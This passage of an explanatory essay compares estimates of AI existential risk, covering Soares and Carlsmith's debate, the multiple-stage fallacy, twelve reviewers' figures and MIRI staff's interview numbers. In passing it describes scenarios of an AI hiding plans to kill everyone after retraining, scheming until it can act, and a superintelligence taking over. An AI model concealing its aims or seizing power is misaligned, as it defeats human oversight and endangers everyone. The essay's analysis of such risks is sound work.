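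Soares's second large reason is that he expects people to handle the danger badly. In one scenario he imagines, developers find their AI drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrain it until the plans no longer appear, which may only teach it to hide them. In another, a government has already deployed a copy of the system in a risky way, so the company that built it decides that its own release would be safer. If people make decisions like these, somebody could deploy a misaligned system even if it doesn't seem especially good.

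It also means that alignment doesn't have to be extraordinarily difficult. Soares said he expected a problem too hard to finish between the day the first team has a sufficiently capable AGI and the day somebody deploys one, not the hardest technical problem in history. He compared hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that a new program will have no bugs.

Carlsmith could easily imagine the rushed release, but he thought that a laboratory head who literally saw a plan to kill everyone would do much more than retrain the model. He also doubted that there would be one short window. He expected developers to spend years working with systems close enough to the dangerous ones to learn something about the real problem, with increasingly useful help from weaker AI. He expected them to extend a system's influence gradually and take it back when they saw trouble. He thought it was misleading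 to picture a single irreversible decision to deploy, made with almost no relevant evidence.

Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about whether a smaller disaster would prompt people to address the danger. Soares doubted that there would be one, because he thought few AI systems would be capable enough to cause a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone. If such a warning did come, he expected people to fail to act on it. He cited the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a 10 trillion dollar warning about biological risks. He predicted that governments would not even ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, although its only defenders are a handful of academics with far less money at stake than AI companies would have.

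Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he pointed out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, severely set back nuclear power. He also described a rogue AI that kills 50 million people before governments stop it by switching off the internet and destroying large numbers of computers. After that, he could readily imagine research bans and threats to bomb any country that built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that this particular event might change things, but he didn't expect an AI's abilities to fall within such a narrow range. Their disagreement about governments therefore depends partly on their earlier disagreement about whether capability arrives in jumps.

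Carlsmith attributed the gap between his estimate and Soares's to the combined effect of many differences rather than a single idea. He was somewhat more hopeful about a long list of things, including timelines, the ease of alignment, the competence of institutions and the chance that the whole discussion rests on some confusion. One reader of the exchange on LessWrong had hoped for a decisive argument that training will produce AI systems with the wrong goals, but found intuitions and analogies that he thought plausible but too weak to support a probability above 95 percent. A second reader disagreed that this was the crux, and thought that misplaced optimism about global coordination mattered more.

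### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method. Multiplying along a chain of premises is valid in itself, since for any three claims

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In 2016, Yudkowsky published a criticism of what he named the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people put the wrong numbers into this formula and get answers that are far too small. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 percent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the same reasoning implied a 25 percent chance once Trump had passed four of them. Prediction markets by then gave him 74 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster assumed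 at the start, so the forecaster should raise the candidate's chances at the remaining two.

Yudkowsky described three errors, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman 2016) quotes him as putting this failure to update "first and foremost". The other two are forgetting that an event can happen without passing through every stage on the list, and preferring moderate probabilities, which lets anyone who lists enough stages make almost anything look unlikely.

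Soares's rule of thumb for the last error is that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of the two, 4.4 percent, and Soares worried that the estimate mostly reflected the format.

The coincidence is not strong evidence that the number of steps determined the answer. If it had, Carlsmith's three-premise version should have given a noticeably higher probability than his six-premise version, but it gave slightly under 5 percent. That result isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent between the two versions.

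Soares ran a better test of the format's effect on himself. He guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total, then quickly filled in 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. The product was about 69 percent, compared with 77 percent for three premises, so the longer list lowered his estimate by roughly half a bit. The gap between him and Carlsmith is nearly six bits. To explain all of it, the format would have had to affect Carlsmith more than ten times as strongly. That isn't impossible for someone whose answers are closer to the middle of the scale, but it needs a separate argument.

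Carlsmith's report had warned of all three errors. He added that squeezing an argument into one or two steps can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. In his replies to Soares, he gave the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Breaking this prediction into its separate events is the right way to see how unlikely it is. He thought the case for AI catastrophe has at least three separate parts: that AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI. If he is right, correcting for them could at most double his 5 percent.

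#### Which side has to get everything right

For balance, Carlsmith had restated the premises as reasons why humanity might be fine, and got a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same calculation. In both versions, catastrophe happens only if every premise holds, so giving moderate probabilities to six premises pushes the chance of survival toward 63 in 64.

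Soares suggested also listing what survival requires. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and work on it competently. Someone who assigned these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent would put the chance of surviving to 2070 at 22.5 percent. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his own. He used them to show that similarly modest-looking guesses favour catastrophe when survival is the outcome that requires several conditions to hold at once.

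Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but disputed that survival requires all three conditions. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and might do so in under 20 years. If the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, 22.5 percent is the minimum probability of survival, much as Carlsmith's 5 percent is the minimum probability of catastrophe. Someone who accepted both lists would then know only that the risk of catastrophe is between 5 and 77.5 percent.

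#### The opposite mistake

People can also fail to multiply when they should. Ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, will all succeed only about 35 percent of the time, which is lower than most people would guess. *The Multi Stage Fallacy and the 10 Lock Problem* (2016) links this mistake to the one Yudkowsky described. In real life, success at one stage often makes success at the next more likely, which may help explain why people don't multiply even when the events are independent. A commenter on Carlsmith's report similarly said that geopolitical forecasters tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and that thinking through the intermediate steps usually lowers their estimates and improves them.

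The blogger Bentham's Bulldog appealed to this opposite mistake when he divided the case for doom into five stages and got 2.6 percent. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, conceded in reply that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but thought the blogger had still made all three of the errors Yudkowsky describes. Someone can call a probability conditional on the earlier stages without really imagining the world in which they happened.

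Harms illustrated the danger with a calculation that errs toward predicting catastrophe. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next 100 years, and somebody who knows nothing about any particular year gives each one a 99 percent chance of survival, the chance that everyone dies comes out at 63 percent, even though 99 percent sounds optimistic. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the general form of this error, in which someone lists many separate ways for something to happen and inflates the total by slightly overestimating the probability of each. Soares's list of things that survival requires could be abused in the same way, since a longer list would make survival look less likely. But he proposed it for comparison with Carlsmith's list, and it is a useful check when used that way.

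Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned, but Yudkowsky has been harsher. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Carlsmith of "a blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" and cited the report as an example of the thinking behind Open Philanthropy's grants. One critic in a LessWrong thread misread Carlsmith's 80 percent for incentives as the chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. Others pointed out that the premise is narrower and concerns strong incentives to build APS systems, and the critic accepted the correction.

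### Twelve reviewers and nearly the same question

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report and published twelve reviewers' probabilities. Soares is the only named reviewer who worked at MIRI. Several of the others are academic philosophers, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are known for their forecasts about AI. In the table, the third and fourth columns come from multiplying each person's answers to the premises, and the last column is the overall probability they gave. All figures are percentages.

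| Reviewer | APS systems possible by 2070 | Catastrophe, if they are | All premises multiplied | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 85 | 90 | 77 | above 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 57 | 44 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 46 | 30 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| *Joe Carlsmith, for reference* | 65 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
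| David Wallace | 10 | 17 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | unclear | – | – | below 0.001 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 0.00003 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

If the multiple-stage fallacy is affecting these estimates, people who also judge the overall risk directly should give a higher number than their premises imply. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44 percent, but he stated 65, a difference of about 1.3 bits. He shared Soares's worry about the fallacy, but he also argued for giving at least a little weight to the views of pessimists. Carlsmith had raised a similar idea in his replies to Soares, an argument with only two steps, the probability of AGI by 2070 and the probability that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right about what follows. Giving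 weight to pessimists' views would raise an overall estimate even if the premises contained no error, so Kokotajlo's extra 21 points can't all be attributed to the fallacy.

Lifland's premises multiply to exactly the 30 percent he stated, and nearly everyone else's match to within about a percentage point. Lifland wrote out the multiplication as his answer, and the others probably multiplied too, so the totals aren't an independent check on the premises and don't show that the fallacy is rare. The form also asked for the probability of catastrophe in scenarios where all six premises are true, and the product is the only consistent answer to that question. Lifland guessed 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe from AI, and he agreed with Soares that a list of steps toward catastrophe biases people toward low estimates.

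Another group gave answers that point in the same direction as Kokotajlo's. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about the premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that their median overall estimate was 1 percent, while their medians for the separate premises multiply to about 0.2 percent. The fallacy could explain part of this difference. But the median of a group's products generally differs from the product of its medians, even when every member is consistent, so we can't attribute the fivefold difference to faulty reasoning without the individual answers. Even the 1 percent estimate is far below 77 percent.

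The median of the twelve stated totals is a little under 3 percent, so Carlsmith was more worried than most of his reviewers. Rohin Shah, who put in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's, reported in the Alignment Newsletter in December 2021 that he got 3 percent, or perhaps 4 after a correction. Soares gave the highest estimate, but Kokotajlo, who was outside MIRI, also thought catastrophe more likely than not.

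Differences over timelines explain little of the spread among the reviewers' estimates, or of the gap between Soares and Carlsmith. The anonymous software engineer was more confident than Soares that APS systems would be possible by 2070, but still put the overall risk at 2 percent, expecting early warnings and corrections to prevent most large failures. Wallace also put the overall risk at 2 percent, but he saw only a 10 percent chance of APS systems by 2070. If they did become possible, his other answers imply about twice as much risk as Carlsmith's.

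These twelve answers to one set of premises are easier to compare than most p(doom) figures, but they are not fully comparable. Soares answered the three-premise version with his own kind of AI in mind. Wallace gave no probability for the final premise, and the anonymous computer scientist may have misread it. The answers also come from different years. Soares's comments date from 2021, while Open Philanthropy added Lifland's review in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and Levinstein's in July 2023, after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations.

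The final premise also differs from the other five because judging it means deciding whether a world run by AI systems would be bad. Soares gave it 100 percent. Aschenbrenner gave it 50 percent, partly because he thought the systems' values might be only slightly wrong, or even better than human ones. His 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe therefore corresponds to about a 1 percent chance that humanity permanently loses power. The superforecasters gave it 40 percent, but Carlsmith said he was especially reluctant to defer to them on this premise because he considers it largely a question of ethics.

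## Figures given in interviews and to the press

The best-known figures from MIRI come from interviews, where speakers have a few seconds to answer an often vague question, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers had a list of premises and time to think about each one. At least three people gave figures this way while they worked at MIRI. Buck Shlegeris said 50 percent in April 2020 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. In September 2025, the columnist Kevin Roose recalled in a New York Times profile that Yudkowsky had once told him 99.5 percent. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the profile as *DoomsdAI*.

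Soares gave most of his figures in the months around the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He told The Times of London "at least 95%", according to an Armenian news item, *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). He told Vox "above 95 percent" for *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. In The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, he compared a newborn's chance of being killed by AI with its chance of finishing high school. Gioino reports his answer about the next ten years.

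| Speaker | Date and outlet | What the figure is for | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | April 2020, Future of Life Institute podcast | "AI-induced existential risk", with no deadline or condition | 50 percent |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Undated conversation, recalled in the New York Times in September 2025 | AI kills the journalist he is talking to | 99.5 percent |
| Nate Soares | August 2025, The Times | Human extinction if current trends continue | at least 95 percent |
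| Nate Soares | Around the book's publication, Vox | Superintelligence kills everyone | above 95 percent |
| Nate Soares | September 2025, The Spectator | Someone born today dies by AI, compared with graduating from high school | "a better chance" |
| Nate Soares | Podcast answer, reported by Gioino in 2026 | Humans are gone within ten years | more than 50 percent |

These figures show what named people were willing to say in public, which Bensinger's survey could not show because it was anonymous. They are weaker evidence of what the same people would answer if they spent an hour considering a precise question. No two rows of the table cover exactly the same event under the same conditions, and four of the six rows come from one man.

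### Shlegeris's 50 percent

Nearly two hours into the episode, the host, Lucas Perry, asked Shlegeris and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah for "the probability of AI-induced existential risk". Shah checked that Perry meant "unconditional on anything" and said 5 percent. Shlegeris said 50 percent, a difference of 4.2 bits in log-odds. The following year, Shah gave an estimate of about 3 percent for Carlsmith's question.

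Perry presumably meant the probability of an existential catastrophe, since a risk exists whenever that probability is above zero. He set no deadline, and "AI-induced" could include people misusing AI as well as misalignment. His question was therefore, if anything, broader than the one Bensinger asked a year later about AI systems that don't do what their deployers want. All five MIRI researchers who answered Bensinger gave at least 66 percent. Shlegeris gave a lower probability than any of them, even though Perry's question should have drawn higher answers.

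He warned that he had not written the numbers down since changing his mind about many of the inputs, but he did give one input, a 30 percent chance that good alignment techniques exist by the time they matter. By good he meant techniques that let anyone who wants to align an AI system do so at very little extra cost. He thought things would probably turn out reasonably well in that case. Without such techniques, he was very pessimistic about a fast takeoff, in which AI capabilities jump suddenly, and he still saw "a very high probability of doom" if they rise gradually.

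These remarks are enough for a rough check on the 50 percent. If humanity always survives when it has good techniques, the whole risk comes from the other 70 percent of cases, and catastrophe must then have a probability of about 71 percent in those:

0.70 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50

That is high, but perhaps not "very high". Suppose instead that the risk is 90 percent without good techniques and 10 percent with them:

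0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

Shlegeris's reasons therefore fit a probability of two-thirds at least as well as they fit 50 percent. The 50 percent is best read as a round number from someone who thought the outcome could easily go either way.

Shah's risk estimate was a tenth of Shlegeris's, yet he thought a 30 percent chance of good techniques was a bit high. He was more hopeful about how people would react. He expected nearly everyone to stop dismissing the problem as weaker AI systems failed in visible ways. Because people don't want to build something that kills them, he thought many would work on alignment, and some global coordination would buy them time. Shlegeris doubted this, and said their main disagreement might be about how well people can coordinate or how strong the incentives to align AI are.

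Earlier in the episode he had asked Shah for an example of the world handling a high-stakes problem well, and Shah named biotechnology. Shah later said that laboratories had studied dangerous pathogens for decades, and made some of them more dangerous, without an accident that killed huge numbers of people. The worst accident he knew of had killed about a hundred. He added that he would change his mind significantly if COVID turned out to be a failure of biosecurity. In his comments on Carlsmith's report, Soares drew the opposite lesson from biotechnology, predicting that even the pandemic would not lead governments to ban such experiments.

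Shah also put a lot of weight on being able to test safety techniques on weaker systems first. Shlegeris asked him to imagine three AIs, one as capable as a dog, one as capable as a human, and one as capable as a thousand copies of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. Some strategies for controlling dogs don't work on people, and a technique for problems that arise only in the third system can't be tested on the first two. This is close to MIRI's argument that developers get only one real attempt, but Shlegeris presented it as a limit on what tests can show and agreed that they would help somewhat.

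#### The conditions on Shah's 5 percent

Shah's "unconditional" estimate of 5 percent depended on two assumptions. The first was that people concerned about the long-term future would keep working on the problem. He had previously given 10 percent for a world in which they did not. The second was a gradual takeoff, which he said he kept forgetting to mention. He accepted Perry's summary that a fast takeoff would raise the estimate from 5 percent to 10.

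The second condition turns out to matter little. Shah put the chance of a gradual takeoff at 95 percent if artificial general intelligence arrives within a couple of decades. Averaging over both kinds of takeoff gives:

0.95 × 5 percent + 0.05 × 10 percent = 5.25 percent

The lowest chance Shah gave for a gradual takeoff was 65 percent, if general AI is centuries away. Even that raises the overall probability of catastrophe only to 6.75 percent, so quoting his 5 percent without mentioning takeoff speed misrepresents him only slightly.

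### Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent

Roose recalls in his profile that, the first time they met, Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. Roose doesn't date the meeting. He had talked with Yudkowsky several times in the months before the profile appeared, but they could have first met much earlier. He also doesn't quote Yudkowsky's words or describe what led up to them, so the evidence for the figure is Roose's memory of the conversation.

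Taken literally, the remark is about Roose's own death. This is a stronger claim than that AI will eventually kill everyone, because Roose would have to live long enough for AI to kill him. If he has a one in 500 chance each year of dying from something else, that risk adds up to 0.5 percent in about two and a half years. Yudkowsky's figure leaves only 0.5 percent for all other causes of death, so on the literal reading AI would have to kill Roose within that time. Yudkowsky more likely meant that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, including Roose, and chose a number to convey how sure he was.

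Roose also doesn't specify whether the figure is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. This could account for the whole difference between 95 and 99.5 percent. If a treaty has even a 5 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe, the unconditional probability cannot be above 95 percent, however certain Yudkowsky is about what superintelligence would do. He told Roose that he would call the book a success if it contributed to an effective treaty, so he was working toward that outcome. But he may have thought the chance of such a treaty was well under 1 percent, in which case 99.5 percent could be an unconditional estimate.

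The Vox article also reports that Yudkowsky "has put the odds at 99.5 percent", but uses the figure to support the claim that a superintelligence would kill us all. Unlike in Roose's anecdote, the event is the death of everyone, and the context implies a condition, that a superintelligence exists. If Vox took the number from a similar anecdote, it turned a remark to one listener into an estimate for humanity. If Yudkowsky gave the number separately, he made two statements, and the one Vox reports is more useful.

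Talking to Roose for the profile, he compared exchanging such probabilities to exchanging astrological signs and said, "Stop making up these numbers." It would therefore be wrong to present 99.5 percent as a figure he was defending in September 2025.

### Soares's "at least 95 percent"

The Armenian item describes the figure Soares gave The Times as the probability of extinction "if current trends continue". It also quotes Soares stating this condition himself, saying that there is almost no chance of avoiding doom "if we don't veer off our current path". TASS's *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI* adds that The Times had asked him about suggestions that AI able to think like a human could emerge within 12 months.

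The condition in the Vox article is slightly different, since the context there is what happens once superintelligence exists. Current trends could continue for years without producing it. To put extinction at 95 percent or more on the current path, Soares must be at least 95 percent sure both that the path leads to superintelligence and that superintelligence would kill everyone. Even 97 percent for each would be too low, since the product is about 94 percent. Strictly speaking, he made a stronger claim to The Times than to Vox, but he probably did not intend the distinction, since he gave almost the same number to both.

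Neither figure includes the chance that humanity changes course. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, Raskin asked how likely it was that humanity would never build superintelligence because it chose not to, and how likely it was that humanity would never build it because it couldn't. Soares gave no probability for the first. On the second, he said that humanity could almost certainly build it and that only the timing was uncertain. The only number he offered was for nuclear war, which might also stop AI development and which he suggested could have a half-percent chance.

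He did not say how likely he thought world leaders were to stop the work in time, so his 95 percent cannot be converted into an unconditional estimate. He told Raskin that he was not 100 percent certain. He called the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone a "slam dunk", but also said there was "plenty of hope" because world leaders might shut the work down. If he thought they had a 30 percent chance of doing so in time, and that this would prevent the catastrophe, his unconditional estimate could be about 67 percent. If he gave them a 5 percent chance, it could be about 90 percent.

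The missing number also makes it hard to compare the 95 percent with his 2021 estimate of at least 77 percent, which had a deadline of 2070 and allowed for the possibility that nobody could build dangerous systems by then.

#### A newborn's chances

Soares told The Spectator that his best guess was that someone born today is more likely to die by AI than to graduate from high school. RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) reported the same comparison a month later. The comparison implies a probability much lower than 95 percent, though it sounds at least as bleak.

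Suppose that nine out of ten children finish high school if AI doesn't kill them first. Let *a* be the probability that AI kills a child before graduation, and *b* the probability that it kills them afterwards. Soares's comparison then says:

*a* + *b* > 0.9 × (1 − *a*)

If AI kills nobody after graduation, *b* is zero, and *a* only has to be above about 47 percent for Soares's claim to hold. If AI may also kill people later in life, *a* can be lower. For example, with *a* at 30 percent and *b* at 35 percent, the child has a 65 percent chance of being killed by AI and a 63 percent chance of graduating. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe in the next 18 years at just under one half could therefore agree with Soares.

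This statement has an advantage over the 95 percent figure because it is unconditional and gives a rough period. It also fits the answer Gioino reports. If there is a better than even chance that humans are gone in ten years, then under the same assumptions a newborn has at most a 45 percent chance of graduating and is more likely to be killed by AI than to graduate.

In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares said superintelligence could arrive within the year or take ten years, but would probably not take 20. On that timeline, a delay alone would rarely let a child born now get through school before it arrived. Most of the gap between his conditional figure of "at least 95 percent" and his unconditional "more likely than not" therefore probably comes from the chance that governments stop the work, unless "more likely than not" was a deliberate understatement.

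#### Interviews in which he gave no number

In the conversation with Bateman, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Soares mentioned other people's estimates of a 25 or 30 percent chance of death. He compared them to a bridge with a 25 percent chance of collapse, which a city would close at once. He added that he thought the numbers were low, but did not give his own. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he also called the numbers low when discussing leaders of AI companies who see up to a 25 percent chance that AI kills everyone. This implies that his own estimate is above 25 percent, but it could be 40 percent or 99 percent.

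Neither host asked Soares directly for his p(doom), so he wasn't refusing to give one. When Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, asked Soares whether he felt afraid that AI would kill him and everyone he loves, Soares said he expected it to, though he didn't always feel afraid. He and Yudkowsky both told Wired in September 2025 that they expect superintelligence to kill them.

The exchange with Wired is in one respect better evidence of Yudkowsky's belief than Roose's anecdote, because it is dated and he was speaking about himself. It is also unconditional, because a person who expects to die from superintelligence expects somebody to build it. But "expect" usually means only "think more likely than not", so the answers put both men above 50 percent without showing how far above. Soares's statement to Raskin that dying from AI is his "top guess" is weaker still, because with three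 or more possible outcomes, the most likely one can have a probability below 50 percent.

Soares told Raskin that he would admit he was wrong if an AI better than humans at all cognitive tasks ran for five years and people were still alive. Under his best model, such an AI would take over within a week, though he allowed that it might need three years. He also accepted a small qualification to the claim that everyone dies, because an AI might keep some people alive for strange purposes of its own, which would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

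### How the conditions disappear

Three other outlets reported the Times interview under different headlines. TASS put the risk at "as high as 95%", which turns Soares's minimum into a maximum. The Armenian site called it a "95% risk". In February 2026, half a year after the interview, BB.LV raised the figure in its headline, *Over 95% that humanity will go extinct due to AI* (2026). BB.LV and TASS both correctly give "at least 95" percent in their opening sentences, but they leave out the condition that current trends continue, so a reader who stops there will take the figure for an unconditional forecast.

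Lists of p(doom) values usually give only a name and a number. An early example is in an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which SSC Podcast (2023) released as audio. The list runs from 2 percent for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to an entry for Yudkowsky, who "seems to think >90%". The words "seems to think" mark the figure as Alexander's own inference. He notes that the 50 percent for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is an answer to only "a somewhat related question". He also warns that the list wrongly suggests that only Yudkowsky is above 50 percent, and says he had trouble thinking of other well-known pessimists who had given a specific figure in public.

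Copying the numbers into a table drops these warnings. Even the entries without a warning involve a choice of which estimate to list. Alexander lists Eli Lifland at 35 percent, which is close to Lifland's guess for any existential catastrophe from AI, but Lifland gave 30 percent for the narrower kind in Carlsmith's report.

In April 2026 an EA Forum user described a tool that searches 392 podcast episodes by meaning. The post, *p doom ranges from 10 to 99 depending on who you ask*, lists several results together, including an estimate of 90 to 99 percent from Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The entry for Yudkowsky has no number, only a remark in which he compares people who accept his arguments but have a lower p(doom) to young scientists who don't yet know how hard their problem is. A search can find where people talk about p(doom), but somebody still has to read the conversation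 to learn what event they meant.

Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI researcher now at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The gap between his 10 percent and Soares's 95 percent is about 7.4 bits. But Soares's figure for the next ten years is "more than 50 percent", and the gap between 10 and 50 percent is only 3.2 bits. More than half of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing a forecast for one decade with a conditional estimate that has no deadline. Since both men gave only a minimum for the decade, the real gap could be larger or smaller than 3.2 bits.

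## Near-certainty without a number, and the case against numbers

Interviewers push MIRI's staff for a number, but in their own writing the staff usually say that catastrophe is very likely without giving one. The two best-known examples are Yudkowsky's April 2022 LessWrong post and the book he and Soares published in September 2025. Yudkowsky has also argued that people should stop exchanging such numbers.

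### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". His pessimism was serious, although the title was a joke and he pretended in a closing exchange that the whole post was one. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people working on the problem should try to improve the odds a little without expecting to survive.

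He measured dignity in log-odds of survival, so a project earns the same credit for each bit it adds, wherever humanity starts. But the effect of one bit on the actual chance of survival depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance of survival before | After one added bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 66.7 percent | 16.7 |
| 5 percent | 9.5 percent | 4.5 |
| 0.5 percent | about 1 percent | 0.5 |

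Someone who believes the last row and counts percentage points may see little reason to keep working. Yudkowsky hoped that counting in bits would help such people carry on without fooling themselves. He warned against assuming that a hopeful scheme will work on the grounds that everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. He thought that people who make one such assumption tend to make more, and are soon planning for a world nothing like the real one.

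In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish divides the post into three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed, that the right response is to maximise the log-odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to think in terms of dying with dignity. He grants the first two for the sake of argument but disputes the third, because he finds the phrase depressing and doubts that it would help him improve the odds.

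Yudkowsky later denied that the post gave an absolute number, which fits this method, since it can rank projects without a starting probability. But the post does hint at one. He recalled working hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50 percent, and he joked bleakly that doubling the present chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%". The joke shouldn't be read too literally, but if he was rounding to whole percentages, the doubled chance was below 0.5 percent and the original below 0.25, which puts the probability of catastrophe above 99.75 percent. It's easy to see why readers came away with a number in mind.

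The LessWrong user Orthonormal told Yudkowsky that the fashion for p(doom) was a predictable result of this post. The post may have encouraged the fashion, but the term is older. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* traces it to an inside joke of the late 2000s.

The post's title also made one man's outlook sound like the institute's. In Bensinger's survey a year earlier, three of the five MIRI respondents had put the chance of avoiding catastrophe from misalignment at roughly one in three.

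### The book's conditional claim

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states what would happen if someone built superintelligence, but gives no probability that anyone will. A reader who expects a ban to hold could accept that claim completely and still have a low unconditional estimate of catastrophe.

Taken literally, the title is also stronger than MIRI's position, because it covers AI built by any method. In *The Problem*, MIRI accepts that there are probably ways in principle to build AI without the defects it describes, but considers this a long-term hope that is unrealistic for systems built soon.

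In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whose five-stage estimate came to 2.6 percent, treats the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as its thesis. Yudkowsky and Soares stand by the title but don't mean it as a claim of certainty. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an answer in the online resources that MIRI's communications team assembled for the book, compares the title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. A doctor might conceivably produce a miracle cure that leaves the friend paralysed, but nobody would mention this before shouting. The answer puts the death of everyone we love at "very high probability" if the international community doesn't intervene, but gives no figure.

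The comparison is a fair defence of a blunt title, but it doesn't show how sure the authors are, because shouting the same warning would be sensible whether the vial were 60 or 99 percent likely to kill.

MIRI's website does have a figure, the "upward of 90%" in *The Problem*, which MIRI put on its site in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. The figure comes after the words "If we were to put a number", and it is one of several statements of confidence in the document, each with its own condition:

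| Condition | What MIRI expects |
|---|---|
| Smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade | "an unprecedented catastrophe" |
| Researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods | extinction, as "the expected outcome" |
| Governments don't step in to halt development | extinction, as "the default outcome" |
| There is no aggressive policy response in the near term | extinction, at "upward of 90%" |

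The estimate of "upward of 90%" in the last row implies a minimum probability for the claim in the book's title. The estimate includes the possibility that companies fail to build superintelligence even without a policy response. If they have a 95 percent chance of succeeding, and extinction can come only from their success, then the probability of extinction once superintelligence exists must be at least 0.90 / 0.95, or about 95 percent.

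A reviewer for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the book's thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. For all three to turn out badly with 95 percent probability, each would need a probability of about 98.3 percent of turning out badly, given bad answers to the others. The authors would reply that the answers are closely linked, since the aims of an AI clever enough to defeat humanity are also hard to test. That makes 98 percent more plausible for the later questions, but the first still needs its own argument.

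### Yudkowsky's objections to p(doom)

In a thread on X, Yudkowsky complained that he had spent two decades telling people to stop going to parties and trading "AI timelines" (guesses about when powerful AI will arrive). Just as they seemed to be listening, he said, they invented p(doom) to trade instead. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces the thread. Its author had assumed that Yudkowsky more or less invented the term, and was surprised that he opposed it.

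Yudkowsky's first complaint is that a probability of doom should depend on what people do. An invented case shows why this matters. Suppose a funder sees a 20 percent chance that one careful company gets a long lead over its rivals, with a 60 percent risk of AI takeover in that case, and an 80 percent chance of a close race, with a 95 percent risk. Her overall estimate is:

0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.88

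She can pay for one of two projects. The first would cut the risk from 60 to 50 percent if there is a long lead, and the second would cut it from 95 to 92 percent if there is a race. The first lowers the overall risk by 2 percentage points and the second by 2.4, so she should choose the second, which she could not have worked out from the 88 percent alone.

Commenters who defended numbers mostly accepted this point. One said they constantly estimate risks under stated conditions, such as whether AI systems turn out to be scheming (hiding their aims until they can act on them) or whether a leading company has three years to spare. Another argued that such conditional estimates are the most useful because they help decide which futures to work on, but also thought it "crazy" never to give an overall probability of takeover when discussing the risk, particularly for someone as opinionated as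 Yudkowsky.

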